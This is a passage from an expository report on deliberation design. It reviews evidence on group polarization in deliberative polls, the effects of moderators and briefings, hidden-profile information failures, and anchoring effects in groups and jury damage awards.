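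The event also attracted few of the strongest critics. Of the 183 critics the researchers invited, 97 stayed away, and they were more opposed to immigration than those who came. The experiment therefore shows how fairly moderate critics behave when they talk to one another, and their views may be easier to change than those of stronger critics. Because every group had the same information, rules and moderation, we cannot tell from the results which of these restrained the enclaves. A later Finnish experiment varied only the discussion rules.

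### Random seating at the budget town halls

On June 26, 2010, AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities to spend a day discussing the federal budget deficit. Participants at each site sat at randomly assigned tables of about ten, with a moderator and reading material that liberal and conservative groups had helped prepare. By chance, some tables had mostly liberals and others mostly conservatives. Researchers could therefore compare similar people seated with different people and attribute differences in their opinions to their tablemates.

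The researchers analyzed answers from 2,793 people at 339 tables. The questionnaire asked about six ways of reducing the deficit, such as raising taxes on the rich or slowing the growth of Social Security and Medicare. The researchers used four of the questions to estimate each person's position on a left-right scale. They then separated movement along that scale from changes of mind about one policy that the scale could not explain.

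People moved further right the more conservative their table was at the start, and further left the more liberal it was. Members of a table also shifted together on individual policies, and this shared movement was about equally strong among liberals, moderates and conservatives. People who called the discussion informative tended to accept more of the other side's proposals, with liberals warming to spending cuts and conservatives to taxes on the rich.

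The researchers reported no polarization. They tested whether conservatives at a conservative table moved right more than everyone else there, and whether liberals at a liberal table moved left more than everyone else there. Neither happened, and a 2007 California event on health care had the same result.

However, Sunstein's law does not require people with strong views to respond more than others. A conservative who sat with conservatives ended the day further right than a similar conservative at a balanced table, which is close to what Sunstein described. The town halls weaken the claim that like-minded company sets off an escalating spiral, but they are good evidence that tablemates influence each other's views.

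The limits of the answer scales are unlikely to have distorted the results much. Only 8.4 percent of liberals had chosen the most liberal answer to every question beforehand, and no conservative had chosen the most conservative answer to every question. Participants filled in the last survey privately, so the researchers doubted that people were just conforming. Private answers do rule out agreement meant to please the group, but someone who spends all day with nine people who agree with one another may come to share their view.

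When influence is this even, left-leaning tables push their members left about as much as right-leaning tables push theirs right, so with random seating the effects roughly cancel across a large event. A single jury or committee has no other groups to offset its errors.

### Whether composition decides what people say

According to the argument explanation, a group's membership produces a lopsided pool of arguments, and that pool then moves the group. Most experiments observe only the group's membership and its final views. In *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026), Young Jee Kim examined the arguments in between, using transcripts of an online deliberative poll of young American adults.

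Kim sorted the arguments in the transcripts and compared them with each group's starting views, across 453 combinations of group and issue. The starting balance of opinion predicted neither a lopsided set of arguments nor polarization. Fewer than half the combinations polarized. Groups that moved at random would polarize about half the time, so this result is consistent with there being no law of group polarization. The Colorado groups polarized 87 percent of the time.

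Kim's result seems to conflict with *Beyond Polarization*, which found that groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved toward it, but the two could both be right. Discussion may well move a group even if its members' starting opinions have little effect on what they say, at least when a briefing supplies arguments for both sides and the format gives everyone a turn. A member who privately favors a policy can still raise an objection from the briefing.

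Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. If the groups were formed by lot, as they usually are in deliberative polls, few would have leaned heavily to one side, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Composition did matter in the town halls, which had far more participants. Kim's study therefore supports only the claim that a well-run poll with ordinary mixed groups need not produce lopsided discussion. It provides little evidence about real enclaves.

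### Three ways to seat people

Random assignment is the easiest plan to defend, because the organizer does not need to know anyone's opinions in advance and cannot be accused of arranging the outcome. It also allows the kind of analysis the town-hall researchers did. But small groups drawn by lot are often uneven. If the 60 people in the tax example sit at six tables of ten, each table has about an 8 percent chance of containing one opponent or none. In a population that divides equally, about 11 percent of tables of ten will have at least eight people on the same side.

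Deliberate mixing removes that risk, and in the tax example it would put three or four opponents at each table. The Finnish experiment went further by giving both sides equal numbers, and its mixed groups showed the largest change of any. The experiments with evenly split undergraduates also support equal numbers, since each side moved a long way toward the other. A mixed table with only one dissenter resembles the majority-and-minority groups that Lamm and colleagues described, in which the minority joins the majority.

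Equal numbers can mislead participants about public opinion. If two thirds of the public support the tax, people at a table with five supporters and five opponents may think the question is more evenly balanced than it is. An organizer who mainly wants to expose people to the strongest arguments can accept this, and can weight the final survey answers to match the population. An organizer who wants the tables themselves to represent the public should seat opponents in proportion to their share of the public and avoid leaving any of them alone at a table.

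There is a serious argument for letting people with little power deliberate separately. Critics of deliberation say that skill in arguing goes with education, class and other advantages, so the people who most need to be heard defer to those who speak well. In 1994 the political theorist Jane Mansbridge called for "enclaves of protected discourse and action" as part of a just society. Christopher Karpowitz and two colleagues later gave qualified support ("two cheers") to enclaves of the disempowered. For example, tenants who have only discussed rent with their landlord in the room may need to meet alone to find out that they share a complaint and to put it into words.

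The experiments on enclaves do not test this argument, because the Colorado and Finnish studies grouped people by opinion. Like-minded people with good incomes and educations gain little protection from meeting separately. A fair test would group people by status, have half of the disadvantaged participants meet alone first, and measure whether they then spoke more and won more points in a mixed discussion than the other half.

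Starting in enclaves and mixing later is meant to keep the benefits of enclaves while limiting the damage. None of the experiments described here tried this sequence, so the case for it rests on reasoning from the mechanisms. An enclave could bring out arguments that its members would not have voiced in mixed company. But if repeating opinions hardens them, as Brauer and colleagues found, people will leave a long enclave stage less willing to change their minds. This suggests keeping the enclave short and asking its members to list arguments, including the best ones against their own view, rather than agree on a position. Members who have not announced a verdict also have less to defend afterward.

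### Signs that the plan is failing

When seats are assigned at random, the organizer can plot how far each table moved against where it started. If tables that began on the left finished further left and tables that began on the right finished further right, the seating lottery is influencing people's conclusions. These shifts can partly cancel out in a large event's average, but each participant's conclusions still depend partly on the one table they sat at. Randomly reseating people partway through would expose them to a second group, though it would also break up groups that have learned to talk frankly.

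In mixed groups, a minority that keeps moving toward the larger side, whatever the issue, is a warning sign, because good arguments should sometimes favor the smaller side. A follow-up survey helps distinguish persuasion from pressure, since people who gave in to pressure may return to their old opinion once they are home. In the Finnish experiment, 14 of the 44 critics in mixed groups had crossed to the permissive side by the end of the day, and 13 were still there three weeks later, which is some evidence that they had really changed their minds.

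Silence is another warning sign, since a mixed group gains nothing from members who do not speak. Transcripts make this easy to check. Kim's *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* used 9,810 speeches from 116 groups to study how more and less socially advantaged people took part. It also compared each group's change of opinion with its more advantaged members' earlier views. An organizer without transcripts can ask the moderators to tally who talks.

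Trouble in an enclave usually shows in the discussion before it shows in the survey. Members repeat one another's points, offer fewer new arguments, and cannot state the other side's case in a form that side would accept. The Finnish like-minded groups made about 51 contributions each, compared with 71 in the mixed groups, so when a group runs out of things to say early, its members may already agree. A factual quiz at the start and end is also easy to run, and the results for the Finnish supporters suggest looking first at the people whose scores did not improve.

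The organizer should also count the people who did not attend and compare their first survey answers with those of the people who did, which takes a few minutes. If a policy's strongest opponents declined the invitation, even mixed tables will not include them, and the final survey will show a moderate group whatever happened in the discussion. The comparison can reveal that the group was skewed before deliberation began.

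## Supplying information and moderating the discussion

After recruiting participants, the organizer has to decide what they read, who leads the discussion and what each group must produce. A deliberative poll uses a standard procedure for these decisions. Fishkin and colleagues explain most of its steps as ways to counter the two causes of group polarization that Sunstein emphasizes, a lopsided pool of arguments and social comparison.

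### A deliberative poll, step by step

Organizers start with a random sample of the public, usually several hundred people. They pay participants, cover their travel and keep calling people who do not respond, because an open invitation would mostly attract those who already care about the subject. They then assign participants to small groups at random, so that most groups are varied enough to avoid hearing arguments mostly from one side. The sample is never perfect, and according to Luskin and colleagues, men, young people, people with less education and people with little interest in the topic are the most likely to be missing.

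Participants take the first survey before they see any of the organizers' material. This gives the researchers a baseline, though it does not block any cause of polarization. Because the survey is private, nobody begins the event having announced a position they feel bound to defend.

The organizers then hand out a briefing that an advisory committee of people with opposing views has checked for balance and accuracy. In America in One Room, the briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each of 47 policy proposals, and short videos summarized them. Even if everyone in a small group favors a proposal, the briefing gives them the arguments against it.

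In the small groups, trained moderators lead people through the arguments in the briefing, invite new ones, and avoid hinting at their own opinions. They do not allow a show of hands, so members can raise an argument without saying which side they are on, which weakens social comparison. This protection is only partial, because someone who attacks a wealth tax all afternoon has made her view fairly clear, and nothing in the procedure stops her from hardening that view by repeating it.

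Each group produces only a set of questions for the experts. Its members can agree on a question while disagreeing about the answer, so they feel little pressure to converge. Experts with opposing views then answer the questions in front of all the participants, which brings in arguments that nobody in a given group had thought of. Fishkin and his co-authors also expect writing questions to change how people reason. They draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning to defend a position from reasoning to find the right answer. People do more of the second kind when they expect to have to justify their judgments to others.

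Finally, participants fill in the survey again in private, so those who disagree with their group can say so without anyone knowing.

### Results from 21 polls

Luskin and colleagues pooled 21 deliberative polls to see how often groups went wrong through homogenization, polarization or domination. The topics ranged from the British monarchy to crime in Bulgaria. Eleven polls took place in the United States and five in Britain, and sixteen of the 21 met in person. They treated one small group's opinions on one issue as a case, which gave 2,601 cases from 372 groups, although their list of the individual polls adds up to 397 groups. They scored each case for all three problems, with attitudes measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

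| Effect | Average size | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |

The negative figure for polarization means that group averages moved very slightly toward the middle of the scale. In a group of twenty people who lean in favor, the average would move by about this much if five of them lowered their scores by 0.1 and nobody else changed. Homogenization was more common than its opposite but also tiny, about the size of the fall that the control group in the 2022 Meta poll showed just from answering the same questions twice. Luskin and colleagues compared participants with their own earlier answers, not with a control group, so repeated questioning could account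 for most of the homogenization.

These averages are close to zero partly because movements in opposite directions cancel out. A typical group's average opinion moved by 0.092, a little under a tenth of the scale, in one direction or the other. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the cases that polarized moved outward by roughly 0.08 each and those that moderated moved inward by roughly 0.10. A poll with twenty small groups can therefore have a steady overall result while many of its groups shift noticeably.

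Luskin and colleagues credit three features of the polls for the results. First, participants do not have to reach a consensus or make any joint decision. Second, moderators discourage participants from announcing their final opinions during the event. A participant may say that a tariff would raise the price of steel, but the moderators do not want her to say that she opposes the tariff. Third, the polls use random sampling followed by random assignment to groups.

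All three explanations are plausible, but each of the 21 polls had all three features, so the pooled data cannot separate them. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary the features.

Fishkin, one of the paper's authors, invented the method, and Luskin had been publishing on deliberative polls with him for about two decades. This raises a question about the paper's independence. They have posted their data, so anybody can repeat the calculations, but they chose what to measure. Their proposal to judge a discussion format partly by how much polarization it produces is also risky. If researchers made low polarization part of the definition of deliberation, the claim that deliberation does not polarize people would be true whatever happened in the groups.

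### Democrats and Republicans in one room

America in One Room tested the same procedure on harder topics. In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas from Thursday evening to Sunday, in groups of about 13. They alternated between small-group discussions and expert panels, each lasting 90 minutes. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home.

Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that split the parties most sharply. On each of these, before the event, at least 15 percent of Democrats were at one end of the 0 to 10 scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans were at the other, with a majority of each party on its own side. On 22 of the 26, the average Democrat and Republican were closer together afterward. On 20 of them, the parties either converged clearly more than in the control group or ended up on the same side.

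Some of the changes were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 percent before the event to 40 percent afterward. Democratic support for government-funded "baby bonds", which would give every newborn a savings account, fell from 62 to 21 percent. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14, while the control group's ratings barely changed. These were the results on the last day, and some of the effects later faded.

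The choice of proposals probably exaggerated the convergence a little. The researchers selected proposals on which many people had given extreme first answers, and such answers tend to be less extreme the second time because of noise alone. The control group helps to rule this out as the main cause. The parties had been less sharply divided on the other 21 proposals, and they moved significantly closer on only five of those.

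The researchers also looked separately at the people who had started at 0 or 10. These people moved inward on all 26 proposals, and they moved inward more than similar people in the control group did. The comparison matters because somebody who starts at the end of a scale can't move any further out.

The average Democrat moved from 7.16 to 8.56 on rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and the average Republican moved from 4.24 to 6.15. Fishkin and his co-authors count this as depolarization because the two parties ended on the same side, but Democrats and Republicans together had polarized in Sunstein's sense.

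A slanted briefing could also have produced convergence by pushing everyone toward one party's position. A general partisan slant is unlikely, because opinions moved toward the Democratic side on immigration but away from expensive Democratic proposals on the economy. The briefing could still have been slanted on a single issue, and opinions on all five polarized immigration proposals moved in the more welcoming direction.

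### An experiment that varied the rules

The Finnish researchers who had studied like-minded groups discussing immigration later tested how the rules of discussion affect polarization. In 2014 they asked Finnish speakers to discuss the status of Swedish, a minority language that many pupils in Finland resent having to study. They randomly assigned people in like-minded groups to either a structured or a free discussion. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) reported in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* that only the free discussions produced polarization.

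*Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) gives detailed figures from the same experiment. The researchers sent a survey to 35,000 people and received about 7,300 answers. They combined 14 questions into an index from 0 (most critical of Swedish) to 14 (most favorable) and left out everyone near the middle. Of those who came, 187 took part in this comparison, 88 critics and 99 supporters. All received the same neutral pack of facts about the history of the two languages and the current law, then talked for two hours, some in person and some by webcam.

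In the structured groups, a moderator enforced five rules. Everybody should have an equal chance to take part, and people should give reasons for their opinions. There are no right or wrong opinions, and nobody has the final truth on the matter. Participants should respect one another and stay open to other views, including those of people outside the room, and they should try to see the issue from other people's positions. The free groups had no rules, and the moderator watched without intervening.

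| Average change on the 14-point index | Rules and active moderator | Free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of Swedish (started at 4.15) | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish (started at about 10.2) | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Both, counted as movement toward their own extreme | −0.16 | +0.31 |

The free groups moved about a third of a point toward the extremes, and the structured groups moved slightly toward the middle, a difference of about half a point on a 14-point scale. The two conditions also differed on seven of the 14 separate questions, including all three about Swedish lessons in school.

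This is good evidence because the researchers assigned people at random, so noise in the first answers should affect both conditions equally and can't explain the gap. But it is weaker than the headline result suggests. In the free groups, only the supporters' shift was statistically reliable, and the critics' shift of −0.25 could easily have been chance. The researchers also used one-sided tests and accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance, twice the usual limit. They treated the 187 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, because people who talk to each other for two hours influence one another.

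Lindell and colleagues deliberately tested the rules and the active moderator as a package, so it is also unclear which part produced the effect. Some of the rules concern fairness, such as equal participation, but others come close to telling participants to moderate their views. Somebody who has just heard that nobody has the final truth and that other opinions deserve an open mind may feel awkward about marking a more extreme answer, even if the discussion gave her good reasons for it. A future experiment could compare groups that receive only the rules about taking turns and giving reasons with groups that receive only the rules about openness.

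The researchers warn that enclaves formed for an afternoon may differ from real ones, where people probably hold their opinions more firmly. The experiment still supports using rules and a moderator in like-minded groups, because the structured groups did not become more extreme and both measures are inexpensive.

### What 80 studies have in common

Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 studies of group discussion published between 1966 and 2022. The discussions ranged from classroom sessions of under an hour to citizens' assemblies. Of the 67 studies that found an effect on polarization, 29 reported that discussion increased it and 31 that discussion reduced it.

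The split is less even when the studies are sorted by type.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Polarization increased | Polarization decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a moderator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a moderator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| Groups of similar people | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Political science journals | 39 | 35% | 59% |
| Social psychology journals | 19 | 58% | 16% |

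Political scientists usually study moderated, mixed groups that receive balanced information, while social psychologists more often study short discussions without these features. The rows in the table overlap heavily, and we can't tell from a simple count which feature made the difference. The first two rows therefore don't prove that moderators prevent polarization. The Finnish experiment is more informative on this point than the 71 studies in those rows because it changed only the rules and the moderator.

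Caluwaerts and colleagues raise two further doubts. First, political scientists generally expect deliberation to reduce conflict, while psychologists expect groups to go to extremes, and journals may be more willing to publish results that fit their field's expectations. Second, a moderator is often an associate of the researchers. Participants may sense from the moderator what the researchers hope for, and could then give moderate answers even if the discussion has not improved.

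The studies in the review also measured polarization in different ways. About half of the studies on opinions measured a group's movement toward one extreme, as Sunstein does, while others measured whether people moved apart toward opposite ends. A further 24 studies included measures of how much people disliked the other side. Discussion reduced this dislike more often than it reduced differences of opinion, which fits the large changes in party feelings in America in One Room. The review is most useful for showing what researchers have studied. It does not estimate how much a moderator changes a group's views, and nearly all of the studies measured opinions immediately after the discussion.

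### Information that stays hidden

A group may polarize when it hears many arguments for one side. It can also choose badly because members don't share what only they know. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which a group can identify the best choice only by combining facts that its members hold separately.

Suppose three members of a library board must choose between a north site and a south site. The south site has four advantages, and all three members know them. The north site has six, but each member knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each member counts four points for the south and two for the north, and so arrives preferring the south. If they pooled what they knew, they would count six for the north and four for the south.

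Discussion often fails to correct this, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. Suppose each member has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. Three people could mention each advantage of the south site, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Only one person could mention each advantage of the north site, so the chance is 40 percent. On average, the board will hear about three of the south site's four advantages and only two or three of the north site's six. The members will probably leave more confident in the worse choice, even though nobody withheld anything on purpose.

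Social habits make the problem worse. When someone mentions a fact the group already knows, the others nod and add to it, but only one person can vouch for a new fact. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer, and in this example everyone prefers the south site.

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among hypothetical candidates for student president. When all members had read all the facts, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the favorable facts about that candidate among the members, an arrangement called a hidden profile, most groups chose someone else. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled many later experiments of this type in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups spend far more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and that groups with a hidden profile find the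 best option much less often than fully informed groups.

Caluwaerts and colleagues list this bias among researchers' explanations for polarization, since a group that discusses only what everyone knows tends to confirm its starting view. Much of the evidence comes from puzzles with a correct answer, which most policy questions do not have. But members of a citizens' assembly do hold different facts. A nurse may know why patients miss appointments at a clinic, and a bus driver may know which stops are empty.

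A briefing booklet helps by turning unshared facts into shared ones, but it covers only what its writers knew. It could even make the nurse's knowledge less likely to come up, because it gives everyone a long list of common facts, each of which ten or more people might mention. A moderator can ask each person what they know from their own work or life that the booklet leaves out. This works best before the group starts comparing options, because people who have already formed a preference tend to choose facts that fit it.

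### How much comes from the briefing and how much from the talk

A deliberative poll surveys people before the briefing and after the last discussion, so the usual results combine the effects of reading, listening to experts and talking. Separating these effects would be useful. If most of the change in opinion comes from the briefing, the people who write the booklet influence the outcome more than anyone in the room, and good moderation will do little to correct a bad booklet. If most of it comes from the discussion, social pressure is a bigger concern for the organizer.

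Fishkin and his co-authors think information alone does little. They cite two experiments inside deliberative polls, by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues and by Justin Sandefur and colleagues, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Farrar's team worked with residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut, who discussed the future of the local airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The researchers randomly chose which topic each half of the participants discussed first, so after the first discussion they could compare people who had talked about a topic with people who could only read about it. Discussion made a sizable difference to opinions on revenue sharing, which few residents had thought about before, but little difference on the airport, which people had been arguing about for years.

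Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached a different conclusion after studying a citizens' jury on a disputed road through an Australian rainforest. They measured the jurors' opinions at several points and found that these changed mostly in the first phase, when jurors were learning about the issue, and much less during the formal discussion that followed. They concluded that much of deliberation takes place inside people's heads. However, they studied only one small jury, without a comparison group, and the jurors had plenty of chances to talk informally while they were learning.

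The two results may be compatible. People who receive a booklet at home have no particular reason to read it carefully. The jurors in Australia knew that they would soon have to discuss the issue and make recommendations, one of the conditions under which Kunda expected people to try to be accurate. In that case, some of the effect of a discussion comes from expecting it. Luskin and colleagues suspect the same of deliberative polls, which they think make participants feel more accountable for their opinions than everyday conversation does.

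In the Finnish language experiment, everyone read the same fact pack, and the groups still ended half a point apart depending on how they talked. So the manner of discussion can matter independently of the information. But the fact pack may have moved all the groups in the same direction, by more or less than half a point, and comparing the two conditions would not reveal that shift.

A cleaner test would randomly assign people to receive a briefing and a discussion, only the briefing, only the discussion, or neither. The briefing-only group should also have to explain their opinion to somebody afterward, so that they have as much reason to pay attention as the others.

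### Slanted briefings

Advisory committees can catch false statements and one-sided language, but they are less likely to notice a missing option. Suppose a city asks citizens whether to build a waste incinerator, and the booklet gives two pages to each side but never mentions expanding the recycling program. The booklet treats both sides equally, yet it steers people away from a third option. In America in One Room, the 47 proposals came from presidential candidates and other policymakers, so participants considered the options that politicians had already put forward.

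Political theorists disagree about what a balanced briefing should contain. An organizer could give each position equal space, or space in proportion to its public support. *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023) describes a third standard, from John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, which is to include every standpoint from which people criticize a policy, however few people hold it. This is the best protection against a lopsided argument pool, because a small group is least likely to think of the rare arguments by itself. But it makes the booklet longer, and participants may not finish it. An organizer can also check a draft by asking a few people from each side to read it and guess which position its writers favor. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the booklet needs more work.

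Lindell notes that participants may pick out the expert statements that confirm what they already think. Some researchers worry that question-and-answer sessions turn into debates won by the most skillful speaker. A balanced panel of four can also become one-sided if the two most engaging speakers agree with each other. To reduce these problems, organizers can hold small-group discussions before and after each expert session, so that participants can prepare critical questions and then examine the answers together. Some citizens' assemblies also let participants call additional experts, which reduces the organizers' control over who is heard.

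### Moderators who steer

In America in One Room, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, with similar figures for Democrats, Republicans and independents. This is reassuring about open bias, but a moderator can steer a group without expressing an opinion. He may ask for reasons only when he finds an argument odd, or let a conversation run on when he likes its direction. His summary may leave out a point he thought was weak. Participants are unlikely to notice this, and the moderator may not notice it either.

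Researchers can detect some of the moderators' influence by having each moderator lead several randomly assigned groups. If groups with the same moderator tend to move in the same direction, and groups with different moderators do not, the moderators are influencing opinions. This check is impossible when every moderator leads only one group, because researchers cannot separate the moderator's effect from that of the group's members. Recordings and a written script for opening and closing each topic also help. Organizers have begun to use software moderators, which treat every group the same way but may repeat the same mistake in all of them.

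Rules about respect and openness carry a similar risk. Moderators probably improve the discussion when they tell people to stay open to other views, but praising participants for meeting in the middle tells them what to conclude.

### Unequal speaking

Studies differ on how equally participants speak. Luskin and colleagues cite an earlier study of deliberative polls by Alice Siu, which found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time. In a 2021 online poll of about 600 young American adults, however, men spoke for about a third longer than women on the first day and about 50% longer on the second, even after allowing for race and education. White participants also spoke more than others. About one person in ten said nothing on the first day, and silence was more common among those with the least education.

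This inequality did not clearly lead to unequal influence. In that poll, groups moved toward the earlier views of their more advantaged members about half the time, as would be expected by chance. The 21 pooled polls gave similar results. Luskin and colleagues also found that advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, with the advantaged moving slightly further whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income. Some of this movement is probably noise.

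These figures measure only whether the group ended up closer to the advantaged members' starting view. Suppose that tenants in a mixed group know about a problem with evictions and never mention it. Other arguments might change both the landlords' and the tenants' minds about rent control, in a direction unrelated to their starting views. The measure would show no domination, although the group missed the most relevant fact any member knew. Unequal speaking is therefore a hidden-profile problem as well as a question of fairness, and an organizer should take it seriously even when the opinion data look balanced.

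Moderators can invite people who have not spoken to go next, limit the length of each turn, or give everyone a minute to write before anyone talks. None of these steps helps when the people concerned are absent. Lindell reports that in the Finnish experiment on immigration, the hardening of opinions against immigrants was partly linked to how few immigrants were in the discussion groups. This does not prove that their presence would have changed anyone's mind, but a briefing written by researchers is a weak substitute for hearing from the people it describes.

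## Controlling first numbers, first speakers and the order of questions

Even when everyone in a group speaks, someone has to speak first, and some question has to come first. An organizer who chooses the order can change the result without adding or removing any arguments. The effect is easiest to measure with numbers, so much of the research concerns estimates, prices and sums of money.

### How a stray number changes an estimate

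In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65, although everyone had watched the number come from a wheel.

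Psychologists often summarize such results with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 would mean their estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

The review chapter *Anchoring effect* calls anchoring pervasive and robust. Researchers have found it in guesses about the temperature in Antarctica and the likelihood of nuclear war, and in price estimates, negotiations and legal judgments. Its cause is less certain. People may start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, usually stopping too early. Or thinking about the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it. For example, a buyer considering whether a used car is worth $20,000 may think of its new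 tires and forget the rust.

### How an anchor gets into a group

A figure in the briefing, commonly last year's, can anchor a group before anyone speaks. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, note that an employee's previous performance rating influences the new one regardless of how well the employee did. During the discussion, the first member to name a sum gives everyone else an anchor. An early show of hands can do the same for questions without numbers, because it shows members which answer is normal.

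Experiments have mostly tested anchors that resemble a figure in a briefing. Meub and Proeger (2015) point out in *Anchoring in social context* that experimenters usually give a neutral number to people working alone, whereas in real markets the anchors come from other people's decisions.

Averaging the members' estimates does not remove an anchor. Suppose five committee members estimate the cost of repairing a footbridge. Without any outside figure, their estimates would average $60,000, the true cost. But the information pack includes a leaflet about a different bridge that cost $120,000, and each estimate moves a quarter of the way toward that figure, which raises the average to $75,000.

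| Estimate, in thousands of dollars | Without the leaflet | After reading the leaflet | After Farid and Grace discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Grace | 50 | 67.5 | 50 |
| Hugo | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Ines | 70 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Jon | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |

Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low. Here the leaflet raised every estimate, so the average is $15,000 too high, and it would be just as wrong with 500 members. The leaflet also brought the estimates closer together, which an organizer might mistake for genuine agreement.

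Discussion helps if somebody asks why the leaflet is in the pack. If Farid and Grace then return to their own figures, the average falls to $67,500, and if all five do so, the error disappears. If nobody asks, each member hears four other inflated estimates and probably becomes more confident in his or her own.

The order of speaking can bias a group even when the materials contain no figure. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, show with a mathematical model that the consensus of a group of fairly rational people depends on the order in which they speak. In a simpler example, three people privately think that a new library should cost $10 million, $20 million and $60 million, an average of $30 million. Each person in turn states their current figure, and the other two move halfway toward it. After one round, their average is about $21 million if they speak from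 lowest to highest, and $40 million if they speak from highest to lowest. Nobody favors any speaker, but the first speaker has extra influence because the first figure also changes what the later speakers say.

### Do groups resist anchors better than individuals?

*Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (Meub and Proeger, 2017) compared individuals with groups. In its 2014 draft, groups of three answered 15 questions, five each about facts, probabilities and prices. Groups reduced anchoring on the factual questions but did not eliminate it. On probabilities and prices, an outside anchor biased groups as much as it biased individuals.

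The footbridge example helps explain the difference. A member who knows the length of a river can show the others that an anchor is wrong, but no member can prove that another's figure for the value of a painting is too high, so that anchor is harder to dismiss. Most questions that citizens' assemblies discuss, such as how much to spend on flood defenses, are more like valuing a painting.

In three studies, de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018, *The anchoring-bias in groups*) found that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. Groups were less susceptible when members had to account for how they reached their decision, or when they had a competitive motive. The researchers found evidence that the anchor quickly influenced each member's own preference, but no evidence that it biased the information members exchanged afterward. This suggests that a moderator who only keeps the discussion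 balanced may be acting too late to prevent anchoring.

Researchers disagree somewhat on how to read these results. A 2023 article by the engineer Giulia Palombi and colleagues in the *Journal of Organization Design* cites both sets of experiments as evidence that groups tend to be less anchored than individuals. One proposed explanation is that members' own preferences act as additional anchors and so would dilute the outside one. However, Meub and Proeger found an advantage for groups on only one of their three kinds of question. The explanation also requires members to form their preferences before they see the anchor, or at least independently of it. In the footbridge example, four colleagues' preferences would not dilute the leaflet's effect, because all four had read it.

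### The sum a plaintiff asks for

A plaintiff's lawyer often names a sum before the jury decides on damages. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) reports that numerous studies show this number strongly affects jurors' awards, whatever the strength of the evidence. The problem is worst for pain and suffering, which have no market price.

Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein ran the best-known experiment, published in 1996 as *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*. Students read about a woman who blamed her birth control pills for her ovarian cancer. Only the sum she requested varied between students.

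| Sum requested | Average award |
|---|---|
| $100 | about $1,000 |
| $20,000 | about $36,000 |
| $5 million | about $440,000 |
| $1 billion | about $490,000 |

Larger requests also made the students think it more likely that the pills had caused the cancer, although the sum has no bearing on that question. A request of $1 billion brought the plaintiff hardly more than a request of $5 million, so the effect seems to level off.

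Experiments conflict on whether an outrageous demand backfires, as some lawyers think it will. In an experiment by Marti and Wissler, reported in Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, mock jurors considered requests of $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. The $15 million request produced higher awards than the $1.5 million request, but jurors reacted against the $25 million request as overreaching. Chapman and Bornstein found no such backlash even at $1 billion, so lawyers cannot rely on jurors to punish an absurd figure.

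The wording of a request matters as well as its size. Researchers gave 180 jury-eligible adults a personal injury case in which the plaintiff asked for either a lump sum of $175,000 or a rate of $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month for two years, all about the same total. A comparison group saw no request. Awards were larger after the lump-sum and hourly requests than after the monthly request or no request. If people simply moved toward whatever number they saw, $10 an hour would have produced the smallest awards. Perhaps the hourly request led to larger awards because $10 seemed modest for an hour of pain.

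The students in Chapman and Bornstein's study decided alone, whereas real jurors can argue about a lawyer's demand. Shari Diamond and colleagues had rare access to real deliberations because a court let them film civil juries in Arizona. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (2011), they reported that jurors often treated plaintiffs' requests with skepticism.

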